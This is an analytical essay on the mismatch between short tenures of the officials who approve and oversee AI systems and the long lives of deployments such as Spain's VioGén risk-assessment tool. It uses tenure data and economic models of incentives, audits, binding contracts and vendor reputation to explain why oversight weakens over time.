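# Short overseer tenures and long-lived AI deployments

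## Overseers, AI deployments and why their lifespans differ

Governments and companies assign people to approve the AI systems they use, monitor how well they work, and change them or switch them off when necessary. These people tend to leave their posts within a few years, sometimes within months, while the systems can stay in use for much longer. This gap affects how carefully people review a system before approving it, since its failures may appear after they have left, and whether anyone who comes later can work out why the system does what it does.

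Spain has faced this problem since 26 July 2007, when its Interior Ministry launched VioGén, a system that estimates how likely a victim of gender-based violence is to be assaulted again. Police officers enter what they know about a case, and a statistical model returns a risk level. Each level has its own protection measures, from basic monitoring to intensive surveillance (Sanz Gallardo, *AI that suggests solutions*, 2026). Police have used VioGén for nearly three million assessments, and it held 106,972 active cases in October 2026 (Europa Press, *Interior detecta en VioGén 106.972 casos activos*, 2026).

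Five interior ministers have been in charge of VioGén. Alfredo Pérez Rubalcaba held the post at the launch and left in 2011. Antonio Camacho followed for about five months, Jorge Fernández Díaz for nearly five years and Juan Ignacio Zoido for nineteen months, and Fernando Grande-Marlaska took over in June 2018. His tenure of eight and a half years shows that some overseers stay. But VioGén comes directly under the Secretary of State for Security, according to the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025), and three people held that job under Grande-Marlaska alone.

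Another handover was under way in December 2026. Grande-Marlaska was by then only an acting minister, and his ministry was preparing a new risk-assessment protocol after studying dozens of murders and attempted murders. According to Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, the next government will have to put it into force. Unless that government keeps the same people, its officials will answer for a protocol whose contents others chose.

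An *overseer* is a person in government or a company with authority to approve, monitor, change or stop an AI system. Overseers include a minister, the official who owns a software contract, the director of the US government's AI testing centre and the head of safety at an AI company. A police officer who reads a VioGén score and decides how to handle one woman's case is not an overseer, because that officer has no say over the system. *Tenure* is the time one person spends in one post, and expected remaining tenure is how much longer that person is expected to stay. *Turnover* is the replacement of people in a set of posts, usually given as the share replaced each year.

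A *deployment* is an AI system in continuing use for a task. Some long-lived deployments are AI only in a loose sense. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* describes VioGén as an actuarial model, which makes it more like an insurer's risk tables than a chatbot. VioGén still raises the same question of oversight, because many people act on its output and seldom overrule it. Sanz Gallardo cites an audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, in which officers kept the computed score in 95% of assessments.

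### The deployment, the model and the contract

A deployment can outlast the model inside it, and VioGén is again an example. Successive administrative instructions changed how it assesses risk, and in 2025 the ministry replaced it with VioGén 2. The Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025) described this as a newly designed digital platform together with a "Protocol 2025", which compiles the instructions issued since 2018. Little of the original system may remain, but the police still use VioGén for the same task and under nearly the same name. By that definition, the deployment has run continuously for nineteen years.

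The Spanish state decides when to change VioGén, but an organisation that builds a service on a commercial language model rents the model over the internet, and the developer decides when to retire it. Developers retire models quickly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, as retired on 5 August 2026. Claude Haiku 3, released in March 2024, lasted until April 2026. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice, and its user guidance says it has historically deprecated most models (announced that they will later be shut down) around a year after release. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models. It will shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after release, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in January 2027, after about 29 months. Customers who have trained their own variant of an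 OpenAI model lose it on the day the base model is shut down.

The contract sets who supplies the service, at what price and until when, but it need not end when the model is retired or the task is finished. Suppose an agency had signed a three-year contract in August 2025 for a service built on GPT-5. The supplier would have had to switch to another model before half the term was over. When the contract ended, the agency would probably still have the same work to do, so it would renew or buy a similar service from another supplier.

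OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against the old and new models and to compare outputs, speed and cost before switching. This is sound engineering advice, and a team that follows it will learn whether the new model can do the old one's job. But the comparison doesn't revisit the questions that whoever first approved the system settled, or should have settled, such as whether to use AI for the task at all, which errors to tolerate, and how people affected by a result can contest it. A team can pass the comparison every year for a decade without anyone returning to those questions, and would then be running a new model under a ten-year-old approval.

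When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, and an engineer has to choose a replacement. Google often redirects the requests to another model instead. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, deprecated it eight weeks later on 8 October, and from that day automatically sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, lists two later cases. Google began rerouting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 December 2026, and from 15 December it will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon, generally available only since 13 October, to Gemini 4 Carbon. This is convenient for busy customers, but it means that the model an overseer is responsible for can change without anyone in the organisation deciding to change it, and possibly without anyone there noticing.

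Renewal can be more thorough. According to Sanz Gallardo, the 2025 reform of VioGén revisited some of the original choices. It abolished the "no risk" category, which had led to serious underestimates, and required officers to gather contextual information in interviews. But the reform came eighteen years after the launch and followed years of public criticism.

### How a system drifts

Even without a planned replacement, a deployed system seldom keeps working as it did when it was approved. *Drift* is a change over time in how, or how well, a deployed system works, caused by changes in its data, model or use.

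Changing data is the oldest of these causes. Designers fit a model to past cases, and later cases differ from them. RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Grande-Marlaska announced new indicators for VioGén 2, including digital harassment and economic control. Digital harassment is a plausible example of drift. Hardly anyone carried a smartphone in July 2007, so abuse by phone is unlikely to have weighed much in the original risk factors. Economic control is far older than VioGén, so adding it now more likely reflects a better understanding of violence than a change in the violence. The distinction matters to the overseer because drift calls for regular re-checking against new cases, whereas a better review could have found a missing indicator at the start.

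Telling the two apart requires measurements repeated over time, which the best-known figure on VioGén's errors does not provide. Sanz Gallardo relays an analysis of data published by the *New York Times*, in which 55 of 247 women murdered after a police evaluation had been rated at low or negligible risk. The figure pools many years, so it cannot show whether such misses became more or less common. It also does not give an error rate, because it leaves out the women who had the same rating and came to no harm.

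Vendor updates change a system by altering the model while the task and data stay the same. Google's rerouting is the clearest current example. In its notice about Gemini 4 Argon, Google warns that the replacement can use more computation on complex tasks, which may raise costs and slow responses, so even a successor with the same interface behaves differently.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) gives some idea of how large such a change can be. The study put identical questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, about chance for a yes-or-no question, partly because the June version was less inclined to follow an instruction to reason step by step. Over the same three months, the older GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. These percentages should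 not be taken to describe models in 2026, but the test design is still relevant, as is the finding that the two models changed in opposite directions. A customer who had approved either model in March could not have guessed from the word "update" whether it would improve or deteriorate.

A system can also drift while its model stays the same, because people begin to use it for something else. VioGén's risk level was meant to inform police officers, who formally remain free to change it. Sanz Gallardo argues that it has in practice become a "concealed decision", and that it also shapes the information judges use when ruling on protective measures. A score that is good enough to inform a decision may not be good enough to replace it. How far this counts as drift is uncertain. There is no earlier figure to compare with the 95%, so officers may have deferred to the score from the first day, and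 sharing information with other institutions was among the system's original aims. The risk for an overseer is the same either way, because approval for one use is little evidence that the system is fit for another, and a change of use, unlike a change of model, doesn't appear in release notes.

### How long overseers stay

The closest available figures on tenure cover senior officials and project owners in general, few of whom oversee an AI system. They show only how long people stay in the kind of post from which people approve such systems.

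The most recent US source is *Quiet Chaos* (July 2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal government. It counts departures among Cabinet department officials whose appointments need Senate consent. *Political Appointees* (1994), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, is an older benchmark. For Britain, *Defence* (Pollard, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives figures for the senior responsible owners of major defence programmes. A senior responsible owner is the named official accountable for a major government project. *Ajax Vehicles* (Pollard, 2025), another written answer, lists everyone who has held that role for one armoured vehicle programme since November 2015.

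| Person or system | Length | What the number measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate-confirmed officials in Cabinet departments, second Trump administration | 8 months (average) | Only those who left in the first 18 months | Partnership for Public Service |
| US Senate-confirmed appointees without a fixed term, 1981–1991 | 2.1 years (median) | Length of service | GAO |
| UK defence senior responsible owners, 2015/16 | 0.5 years (average) | Time in post | Pollard |
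| UK defence senior responsible owners, 2024/25 | 2.1 years (average) | Time in post | Pollard |
| Senior responsible owners of Ajax, the three who have left | 2.6 years (average) | Completed tenure | Pollard |
| VioGén | 19 years | Launch in July 2007 to December 2026, still running | Sanz Gallardo |
| GPT-5 | 16 months | Release to scheduled shutdown | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 months | Release to retirement | Anthropic |
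| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 weeks | Release to automatic rerouting | Google |

On these numbers, an overseer may well outlast a model and still leave long before the deployment ends. Someone who spends two years overseeing a service built on a rented model should expect the model to change at least once. A service that runs as long as VioGén will probably have many overseers.

The third column matters as much as the second, and the eight-month average is the figure most likely to mislead. It covers only the 27 officials who had left, 11.4% of the total. The other 89% were still in their posts, and the average for these 27 would still be eight months if everyone else stayed to the last day of the presidential term. The average could hardly have been much higher, because the officials had waited nearly five months on average for confirmation, so a typical one could have served only about thirteen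 months before the 18-month window closed.

Data from earlier presidencies suggest that most departures come after such a window. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Placing political appointee turnover in the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations* (2024) found turnover of 1% or less in the first year under all four presidents, with a peak in the third year. By April of the fourth year, total departures came to between 9% and 30% of the positions tracked, so most appointees do not leave within months. Early exits have nonetheless become much more common. The 2026 analysis counted 27 departures, compared with 11 at the same point in Trump's first term and an average of 4.3 under Bush, Obama and Biden. The typical completed tenure of this group cannot be known yet, and GAO's median of 2.1 years, though old, is a better guide to the usual order of magnitude than these early departures.

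The British figures have the opposite flaw of including people who have not left. In an earlier ministerial answer, *Armed Forces*, Chalk (2023) put the average at 20 months and specified that this was the time served by *current* owners. Twenty months rounds to 1.7 years, which is Pollard's figure for 2022/23, so his whole series very probably measures time in post so far.

The same average time so far can correspond to quite different average completed tenures, depending on how tenure lengths vary. If L is the length of a completed tenure, E denotes the average, and the set of posts is stable, the average time so far at a random moment is E[L²] / (2E[L]). When every tenure lasts the same time, this is half the completed length, so an average of 2.1 years so far would imply tenures of 4.2 years. When people are equally likely to leave in any month, however long they have served, it equals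 the average completed length, so the same figure would imply tenures averaging 2.1 years. If a few veterans serve among many people who leave quickly, completed tenures average less than 2.1 years.

The set of defence posts also changed, and Pollard warns that programmes joining and leaving the portfolio affect the average. The government enlarged the portfolio in June 2021, which brought in new owners with no time in post, and the average fell from 1.9 years in 2020/21 to 1.4 the year after. Adding new owners can lower the average even if nobody resigns. The fourfold rise from 0.5 to 2.1 years depends heavily on its two end points. In the eight years between them, the average moved between 1.3 and 1.9 with no clear trend.

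Completed tenures are the better measure where someone has published the dates. The three former owners of Ajax, a troubled armoured vehicle programme, served about 41, 28 and 25 months, and the list has a gap of about two months in 2021 between one owner and the next. Ajax is only one programme and not an AI system, but an outsider would need the same kind of dated list of names for any AI deployment, and a ministry could produce one with very little work.

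Turnover figures can also miss moves inside an organisation. The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* covers lower-ranking US political appointees, of whom 24.6% had left within 18 months. The official data behind it record only departures from the government, not moves between posts. This is a small defect for somebody studying careers, but an AI system loses its overseer when that person changes jobs within the government, even though he or she may still be reachable.

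The same caution applies to the systems. VioGén's nineteen years are also only its time so far, and it makes a good example because it survived. Many deployments presumably end within a year or two without anyone outside hearing of them. The mismatch exists as long as some of the consequential systems are long-lived, and those are the ones an organisation comes to depend on.

### Before the departure and after it

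The mismatch causes two problems. The first, the *horizon problem*, begins while the overseer is still in post. An overseer who expects to leave in a year must spend money and accept delay now for a careful evaluation, while a successor will get most of the benefit. The overseer may therefore undervalue whatever happens after the expected departure. The Partnership for Public Service argues that appointees who expect a short stay have little reason to take on work with slow benefits, and lean towards quick, visible results. The argument is plausible, but the Partnership's data only cover how many officials left, not what they did in office.

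The other problem begins when the overseer leaves, however conscientious they were. Reasons for a threshold, doubts about a data source and promises made to a supplier often exist only in the heads of the people who were there. *Institutional memory* is the knowledge of past decisions that an organisation can still find, understand and use after those people have left. Records help, but they may not last either. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the dashboard on which customers ran their evaluations, and told them to move to another tool. Even when records survive, outsiders may struggle to get them. *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Spain's transparency council gave the Interior Ministry ten days to hand over the technical incidents logged in VioGén and VioGén 2.

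Weak incentives depend on how long an overseer *expects* to stay, whereas lost knowledge depends on who actually leaves and what they leave behind. A minister who fears a reshuffle can therefore have weak incentives even if the reshuffle never happens. A complete archive would help a successor a good deal, but it would do little to make a departing official care about what happens after they leave.

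## Models of what an overseer with little time left will choose

A short calculation shows how large the horizon problem can be. Its numbers are illustrative and describe no real agency.

Suppose a newly approved AI system has a fault that will cause a loss of 40 in year four. An audit costing 10 now would find the fault in time to prevent the loss. At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing the loss is worth 40 / 1.03⁴ today, or about 35.5, so the audit is worthwhile for society.

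If the overseer has a 40% chance of leaving each year, the chance of still being in post in year four is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. An overseer who cares only about losses during their own tenure therefore values the audit at 0.13 × 35.5, or about 4.6, and skips it. The overseer need not be lazy or unusually impatient to do this, because each year of delay multiplies the value of the audit by 0.6 / 1.03, which has the same effect as a discount rate of about 72%.

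The failure may still hurt the overseer after they leave, if a newspaper or a new employer connects it with their approval of the system. Let *b* be the loss the overseer bears from a failure after leaving, as a share of what they would bear in office. The audit is then worth 35.5 × (0.13 + 0.87*b*) to the overseer, which reaches 10 when *b* is about 17%. The value of *b* depends on how likely anyone is to trace the failure to the overseer and how much it then hurts them. If investigators trace only half of such failures, each traced failure must hurt about 35% as much as it would have in office for *b* to reach 17%.

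| Illustrative case | Value to society | Value to an overseer who ignores later losses | Share of blame after leaving that makes the audit worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 35.5 | 4.6 | 17% |
| Chance of leaving is 28% a year | 35.5 | 9.6 | 2% |
| Loss comes in year two | 37.7 | 13.6 | None needed |
| Loss comes in year eight | 31.6 | 0.5 | 31% |
| Audit costs 20 | 35.5 | 4.6 | 50% |

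If an overseer has a constant 28% chance of leaving each year, the median tenure is about 2.1 years, the figure GAO found for US appointees. At that rate, the audit is not quite worthwhile to the overseer, but a slight concern for what happens after they leave would lead them to choose it. The horizon problem is severe when stays are very short, losses are far in the future or safeguards are expensive, and can be mild otherwise.

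The example also assumes that the overseer bears the whole cost of the audit. Many overseers spend other people's money, although they do have to deal with the delay and the dispute with the supplier. If this overseer bore only half the cost, it would be 5, still slightly more than the 4.6 the overseer would expect to gain from the audit.

The calculation leaves out what overseers want from other people, such as reappointment, a better job or a successor who continues their policy. Economists have modelled each of these motives, mostly for politicians and managers. Their models predict different mistakes, some of which have little to do with short tenure.

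### Launches as proof of competence

A *political budget cycle* is a regular change in the level or mix of public spending or taxes around elections. Older theories explained these cycles by assuming short-sighted voters. *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (Rogoff, 1990) showed that they can arise even when voters are rational.

In his model, some incumbents are more competent than others, and competence lasts long enough for voters to care about it. Incumbents know their own competence before voters do. They care about the public's welfare, but they also enjoy being in office. Voters see taxes and immediately beneficial spending before the election, but they see the results of investment only afterwards. Veiga, Veiga and Morozumi summarise the result in *Political budget cycles and media freedom*: incumbents signal their competence by moving money from investment into spending that voters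 notice immediately.

The signal works because a less competent incumbent can't copy it. For example, two agency heads might each have 12 units of staff time to divide between launching AI services and maintaining old ones. A launch takes the able head 3 units and the other 5. If both made two launches, which would be best for either agency, the able head would have 6 units left for maintenance and the other would have 2, but an outsider who sees only launches could not tell them apart. The less able head can't make a third launch, because three would take 15 units. The able head therefore launches a third service to show the difference, which cuts maintenance from 6 units to 3.

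In Rogoff's model, competent officials distort the budget, so a burst of launches before a reappointment is poor evidence that an agency has a bad head. The distortion also helps the public learn whom to keep, and Rogoff allowed that the cycle might even be a socially efficient way to spread up-to-date information about competence. In an AI deployment, however, producing that information means neglecting maintenance, and the resulting problems may fall to a later overseer.

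The model applies when the overseer must impress somebody by a known date and the evidence arrives too late for it. A fixed election meets both conditions, but an unexpected reshuffle or a departure that is already certain does not. An agency head whose successor has been named has no reappointment to win, and so has no reason under Rogoff's mechanism to launch a third service. In the audit example, by contrast, the overseer is careless because departure is certain. When an overseer neglects the work near the end of a tenure, it therefore helps to know whether they still hoped to stay.

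### Effort where others can see it

Veiga and colleagues contrast Rogoff's account with later models in which every incumbent, competent or not, has a reason to manipulate the budget. These descend from a model of managers by the economist Bengt Holmström. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, assumes that nobody knows how able a manager is, including the manager. Output in each period is

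y = η + a + ε

where η is ability, a is effort and ε is luck. Employers see only y. They pay no bonus for good results, but they use past output to estimate ability, and they set the next wage accordingly. Effort today thus raises future wages by making the manager look more able.

In equilibrium, the manager's effort doesn't mislead employers, who know how much to expect and subtract it before they judge the manager's ability. The manager still has to make the effort, because anyone who works less than expected looks less able than they are, a situation Holmstrom compares to a rat race.

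How hard a manager works depends on how many years of pay remain. If the initial uncertainty about ability is as large as the luck in one year's output, and we ignore discounting, this year's output has a weight of 1/2 in next year's estimate of ability, 1/3 in the following year's and 1/4 in the one after that. For a manager with three more working years, an extra unit of effort therefore adds 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 1.08 units, to later pay. If only one more year remained, it would add 0.5, and in the last year it adds nothing. Effort is efficient when an extra unit adds 1 unit to pay, so the manager works slightly too hard at first and much too little later.

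The horizon in this model, however, is the whole career, which may be far longer than tenure in one post. A 35-year-old official who will move on in six months has decades of wages ahead and so a strong reason to impress employers, while a minister about to retire has almost none. The model also predicts that effort declines as employers become sure of someone's ability, even if that person stays. If ability keeps changing, employers always have something new to learn, and effort settles at a positive level. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some of the mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

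Holmstrom's manager has only one task, so the model explains how much effort a manager makes but not how he would divide it among several tasks. *Democracy, visibility and public good provision* (Mani and Mukand, 2007) adapts the idea to a government that supplies two public goods. Ability affects both equally, but luck and outside influences obscure the result of one more than the other. Voters trying to judge ability rationally give more weight to the clearer result, so the government moves resources towards that good. The paper's example is India, which has prevented famines since independence while chronic malnutrition has persisted. Malnutrition kills more people, but famine is more conspicuous because it is concentrated in time and place.

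For an overseer, the two goods could be a pilot and the monitoring of a system already in use. A pilot ends with a demonstration on a known date. When monitoring goes well, nothing happens, and a quiet year could equally be due to luck. If luck adds four times as much variance to the outcome of monitoring as to the outcome of the pilot, a rational superior will put four times as much weight on the pilot. With simple quadratic costs of effort, the overseer will put four times as much effort into the pilot, regardless of what each is worth to the public.

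More accountability can make this worse. Mani and Mukand model democracy as the probability that an election takes place. They find that raising this probability widens the gap between the two goods up to an intermediate level, then narrows it. By analogy, a ministry that reviews its overseers more often but still looks mainly at pilots may get less monitoring than before. Clearer measures of monitoring would address the cause more directly.

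Holmstrom adds a reason to avoid audits that would apply even if they were free. Choosing good projects is part of a manager's talent, so each project tests the manager who proposed it. A risk-averse manager may prefer to propose nothing and claim that nothing worthwhile was available. Auditing a system tests the overseer who approved it in a similar way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the overseer is a good judge of systems, and that the audit comes out clean 90% of the time for a good judge and 50% for a poor one. A clean result raises the estimated chance that this overseer is good to 64%, and a bad result lowers it to 17%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two average to the original 50%, so the overseer takes a risk with no average gain.

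Applying this to audits goes beyond Holmstrom's paper, but the arithmetic is the same. A longer tenure would not remove this reason for neglect. An overseer who plans to stay for ten years has more future pay at stake in the audit's result than one who retires next month.

### Contracts that bind a successor

In the audit example, the overseer stops caring about the system as their tenure ends. Other models instead assume that incumbents care a great deal about what happens after they leave, disagree with their likely successors, and so try to limit what those successors can do.

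*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) models two parties that alternate in office and want to spend on different things. A government can't dictate its successor's budget, but every government honours the debts it inherits. The party in power can therefore borrow to buy more of what it wants now, and later governments must repay by raising taxes or cutting spending. If the other party is in power by then, the cuts fall on programmes that the borrower never wanted. The borrower therefore ignores part of the cost, and this part grows as the borrower becomes more likely to lose office and as the parties disagree more. In the long run of this model, a planner certain of reappointment would issue no debt.

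*Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models parties that disagree about the total level of spending. A conservative government that expects a bigger-spending successor can borrow to limit what that successor spends. Spending then ends up between the levels the two would choose if each were always in power. Borrowing also hurts the conservative, because it makes taxes too low now and too high later, so only a sufficiently "stubborn" government will borrow for this purpose. A big-spending government that expects conservatives next has the opposite incentive, and pays down debt to make spending easier for them.

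An AI contract that is expensive to leave can bind the next minister, as debt can. Suppose a supplier offers a system for 100 with free exit, or for 95 with an exit charge of 30. If the next minister would gain 20 by dropping the system, before any exit charge, they will drop it under the first contract but keep it under the second. The charge then never appears in any account, because nobody pays it, and the departing minister has saved 5. VioGén's administrative instructions bind a successor less, since a new ministry can replace them with its own.

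Careful overseers can also bind their successors. Someone who expects a careless successor might pay in advance for four years of outside audits, or write a right to inspect the system into the contract. Whether this is good for the public depends on which of the two people has better judgment, which can't be determined from the models. Nor can an observer use the models to determine why a particular contract is hard to leave, because a supplier with high set-up costs also has a commercial reason to ask for an exit charge.

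Evidence that governments borrow for this reason is mixed. Pettersson Lidbom (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, studied 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections from 1976 to 1994. He estimated that right-wing governments certain of defeat would have 15% more debt than if they were certain of staying in power, and left-wing governments 11% less. This fits Persson and Svensson's model but contradicts Alesina and Tabellini's prediction that both sides borrow more. Four earlier studies, using American or international data, found no systematic evidence of strategic debt.

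The Swedish result depends on how the incumbents' expectation of losing was measured. It was inferred partly from how often power had changed hands in each municipality, which works only if those places had no other lasting peculiarity that affected their debts. A test for such a peculiarity found none. Even if the result holds, it concerns parties with known and opposed views on spending. Two successive heads of an AI testing centre may agree on nearly everything, and where they agree, the first does not have this motive to bind the second.

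### Why a departing overseer might still look ahead

The calculation at the start ignored the fact that people often take public posts because they want to do some good. Maskin (2010), in *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, puts the desire to leave a legacy first among the things that lead representatives to act for the public, though he adds that it may not always suffice. As a rough guide to when it does, an overseer in the audit example who cares 17% as much about losses after leaving as about losses in office will order the audit even without fear of blame. Plenty of officials must care that much, but fewer would reach the 50% required if the audit cost 20.

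Public spirit reduces the distortion less in Rogoff's model, where incumbents already care about the public but still shift money to visible spending. They do this because they also value office, and perhaps because they believe they are the better candidate.

An overseer's reputation still matters after they leave office, and Holmstrom's model shows how future employers can discipline somebody who isn't bound by a contract. But those employers need evidence before they hire, and they need to know whose work it reflects. Suppose an overseer leaves in year one, the supplier replaces the model in year two, and staff put the system to a new use in year three. If it fails in year four, the former overseer can plausibly blame any of these changes, and may already have been hired twice on the strength of the launch. Reputation works better when a failure comes early and has an obvious cause. In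 other cases, legal liability after departure could increase the overseer's share of the blame, if somebody enforced it.

Firms and parties usually last longer than the people who run them, so perhaps they make their leaders look further ahead. *The Internal Governance of Firms* (Acharya, Myers and Rajan, 2009) models one way this could happen. In the model, an entirely selfish chief executive is about to retire and could take all the firm's cash. But the cash depends partly on the work of a younger manager who expects to take over. If the chief executive leaves nothing behind, the manager has little reason to work hard, and there is less cash to take. The chief executive therefore invests up to the point where leaving one more dollar in the firm yields only one more dollar of cash through the manager's effort.

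The mechanism requires that the firm's assets make the manager's effort more valuable. It works best when the chief executive and the manager both contribute. A chief executive who generates nearly all the cash alone has no need to motivate anyone, and a manager who already does nearly everything has little to learn for the top job. The manager must also have a good chance of promotion. In the American companies that Acharya and colleagues examined, nearly 80% of new chief executives had been among the firm's top executives the year before.

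A deputy who expects to inherit an AI deployment could press a departing overseer to fix it in much the same way, but has less reason to try if a new minister is expected to bring in an outsider. In the model, the chief executive also uses audits and accounts to convince the manager that the assets will be there. If nobody orders an audit of the AI deployment, the deputy lacks that evidence and may not know what is missing until after the promotion.

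In Alesina and Spear's *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition* (1987), a president in a last term follows personal preferences, even if a more moderate policy would help the party win the next election. The vice-president, who has to fight that election, can persuade the president to moderate by offering something worth at least as much as the president gives up. This bargain holds only while each vice-president expects the next one to compensate them in turn. Otherwise, presidents go back to following their own preferences.

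In both models, the organisation's interests are protected, and these may differ from the interests of the people its AI system affects. A party wants to win and a firm wants to keep its value. Even a perfectly far-sighted party or firm might leave a faulty risk score uncorrected if the people it harms can't easily complain.

The remaining objection is that a short horizon can help, because an official with nothing left to win is free to make unpopular decisions. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole weigh the benefits of re-election, which lets the public choose and discipline its officials, against the risk that officials will pander to public opinion. An overseer who is certain to leave can switch off a popular but unreliable system that one hoping to stay may keep running.

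The audit example can produce this reversal if the cost of 10 consists of 4 in money and 6 in unpopularity, which matters only to an overseer who wants to stay. Suppose the overseer also cares 15% as much about losses after leaving as about losses in office. With a 40% chance of leaving each year, the audit is worth about 9.2 to the overseer, who skips it because it costs 10. Once departure before year four is certain, the value falls to 5.3, but the cost falls to 4, so the same overseer orders the audit. An overseer who cares nothing about later losses still skips it, since its value is then zero, so freedom from reappointment helps only if the overseer has some concern for what happens after leaving.

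This comparison also depends on what outsiders can see. In Maskin and Tirole's *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, an official seeking re-election spends on particular groups to show that she shares their concerns. If voters already know how inclined she is to spend, or can't see what her spending does to the deficit, she runs a larger deficit than an official who doesn't have to run again. If they don't know her inclination but can see the deficit, she may instead show restraint. A backlog of AI maintenance is like a deficit because someone has to deal with it later. An overseer who hopes to stay has a reason to let a hidden backlog grow, but may have a reason to reduce one that the agency publishes every year.

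## Models of successors and others who outlast the overseer

When an overseer leaves, the AI system's vendor usually stays, and a successor inherits whatever the overseer approved. Economists model such relationships as repeated games between one long-lived player and a series of short-lived ones. Each short-lived player plays one round, while the long-lived player plays every round and cares about future rounds as well as the present one. A vendor facing a series of overseers is in much the same position as the long-lived player, although economists did not develop these models with AI contracts in mind.

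### Why a vendor might behave well anyway

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, begin their survey with a firm that chooses between high and low effort while its customer chooses between a customised product and a standard one. For an AI vendor, high effort might mean finding and fixing faults promptly. The customised product might be a service that an agency builds its own procedures around. With their numbers, the game looks like this:

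| | Overseer relies heavily on the service | Overseer keeps to basic use |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor makes high effort | Vendor 2, overseer 3 | Vendor 0, overseer 2 |
| Vendor makes low effort | Vendor 3, overseer 0 | Vendor 1, overseer 1 |

The vendor gets 1 more from low effort than from high effort, whatever the overseer does. In a single round, the vendor therefore chooses low effort. The overseer expects this and sticks to basic use, so each gets 1, though both would do better with high effort and heavy reliance. The overseer will rely heavily only if high effort seems at least 50% likely.

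Now suppose overseers think there is a small chance that this vendor always makes high effort, perhaps because its engineers would refuse to work any other way. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that even this small chance is enough to guarantee the long-lived player a high average payoff if every short-lived player sees all previous play and the long-lived player is patient enough. That payoff is at least close to what the long-lived player could get by publicly committing to its preferred conduct, which is 2 for the vendor in the table.

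*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the proof for students. The proof works by limiting how often high effort can surprise an overseer. If the overseers start with a 1% belief that the vendor always makes high effort, that belief more than doubles whenever an overseer thinks high effort less than 50% likely and then sees it. Six doublings take it from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it past 100%. A vendor that always makes high effort can therefore meet at most six such overseers, however long it stays.

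Whether six bad rounds are worth enduring depends on the vendor's patience. If it values each round at 95% of the one before, six rounds at 0 followed by 2 in every later round give it a discounted average of about 1.47, more than the 1 it would get from permanent distrust. At 80%, the average is only about 0.52, so the argument no longer guarantees the vendor more than permanent distrust would give it.

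Turnover alone does no damage in this model. Each overseer stays for only one round, but the vendor still has a reason to behave well because each new overseer knows everything that happened before. So an agency with rapid turnover and excellent records might control its vendor better than one with a long-serving head who keeps all the records private.

The vendor also needs to expect enough rounds. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games that a player's actions can end early, and points out that play may stop long before the short-lived players stop being surprised. A vendor on a short contract that it doesn't expect to renew has little reason to endure six distrustful overseers. A large vendor may still have a reason to do so if other customers hear how it treated this one.

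The overseer must also be able to respond. In the earlier example of a contract that binds a successor, the exit charge would weaken the vendor's incentive, because an overseer who loses trust in the vendor may keep paying the vendor to avoid the charge.

### Noisy results

In the models so far, each overseer knows exactly how much effort the vendor made. Real overseers mostly see results, which can be bad for a quarter even if the vendor was careful, or good even if it was careless. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that under such conditions a player can't indefinitely keep a reputation for conduct that it would not choose in a single round. If the vendor is really an ordinary profit-seeker, its overseers will eventually find out.

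It happens because a small lapse does little harm to a good reputation. Suppose high effort produces a good quarter 90% of the time and low effort 60% of the time, and the overseers are 99% sure that this vendor always makes high effort. Even if they assume that it would otherwise make low effort, one bad quarter lowers their confidence only to about 96%. It would take four bad quarters in a row to bring it below 50%. The vendor can therefore make less effort this quarter with little harm to its reputation, and next quarter it can reason the same way. Each lapse is hard to distinguish from bad luck, but over time the lapses produce more bad quarters than luck can explain.

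The theorem is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg. They measured the vendor's average payoff from the start of the relationship, which depends mostly on the early rounds, and the decline comes later. In the working paper of the same title, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) remark that short-lived players may therefore care about their place in the queue. Early overseers may see the vendor at its best, while later ones may find it relying on its reputation. But the theorem doesn't specify when the decline begins, so a deployment could end before it does.

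A vendor's reputation can last when overseers see its effort directly, because a single lapse identifies the vendor as an opportunist and can make it lose all future trust. Overseers therefore have a reason to inspect a vendor's maintenance work as well as its system's error rate. Finding that nobody ran the scheduled tests is much better evidence of low effort than one quarter of high error rates.

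Other research has found ways for reputations to last despite noise. In a model Wolitzky describes, a different type of player has a small, constant chance of replacing the long-lived one in every round. Overseers then never become quite sure who they are dealing with, so the vendor has to keep proving itself. A takeover or a change of management could have this effect on an AI vendor, provided the overseers hear about it.

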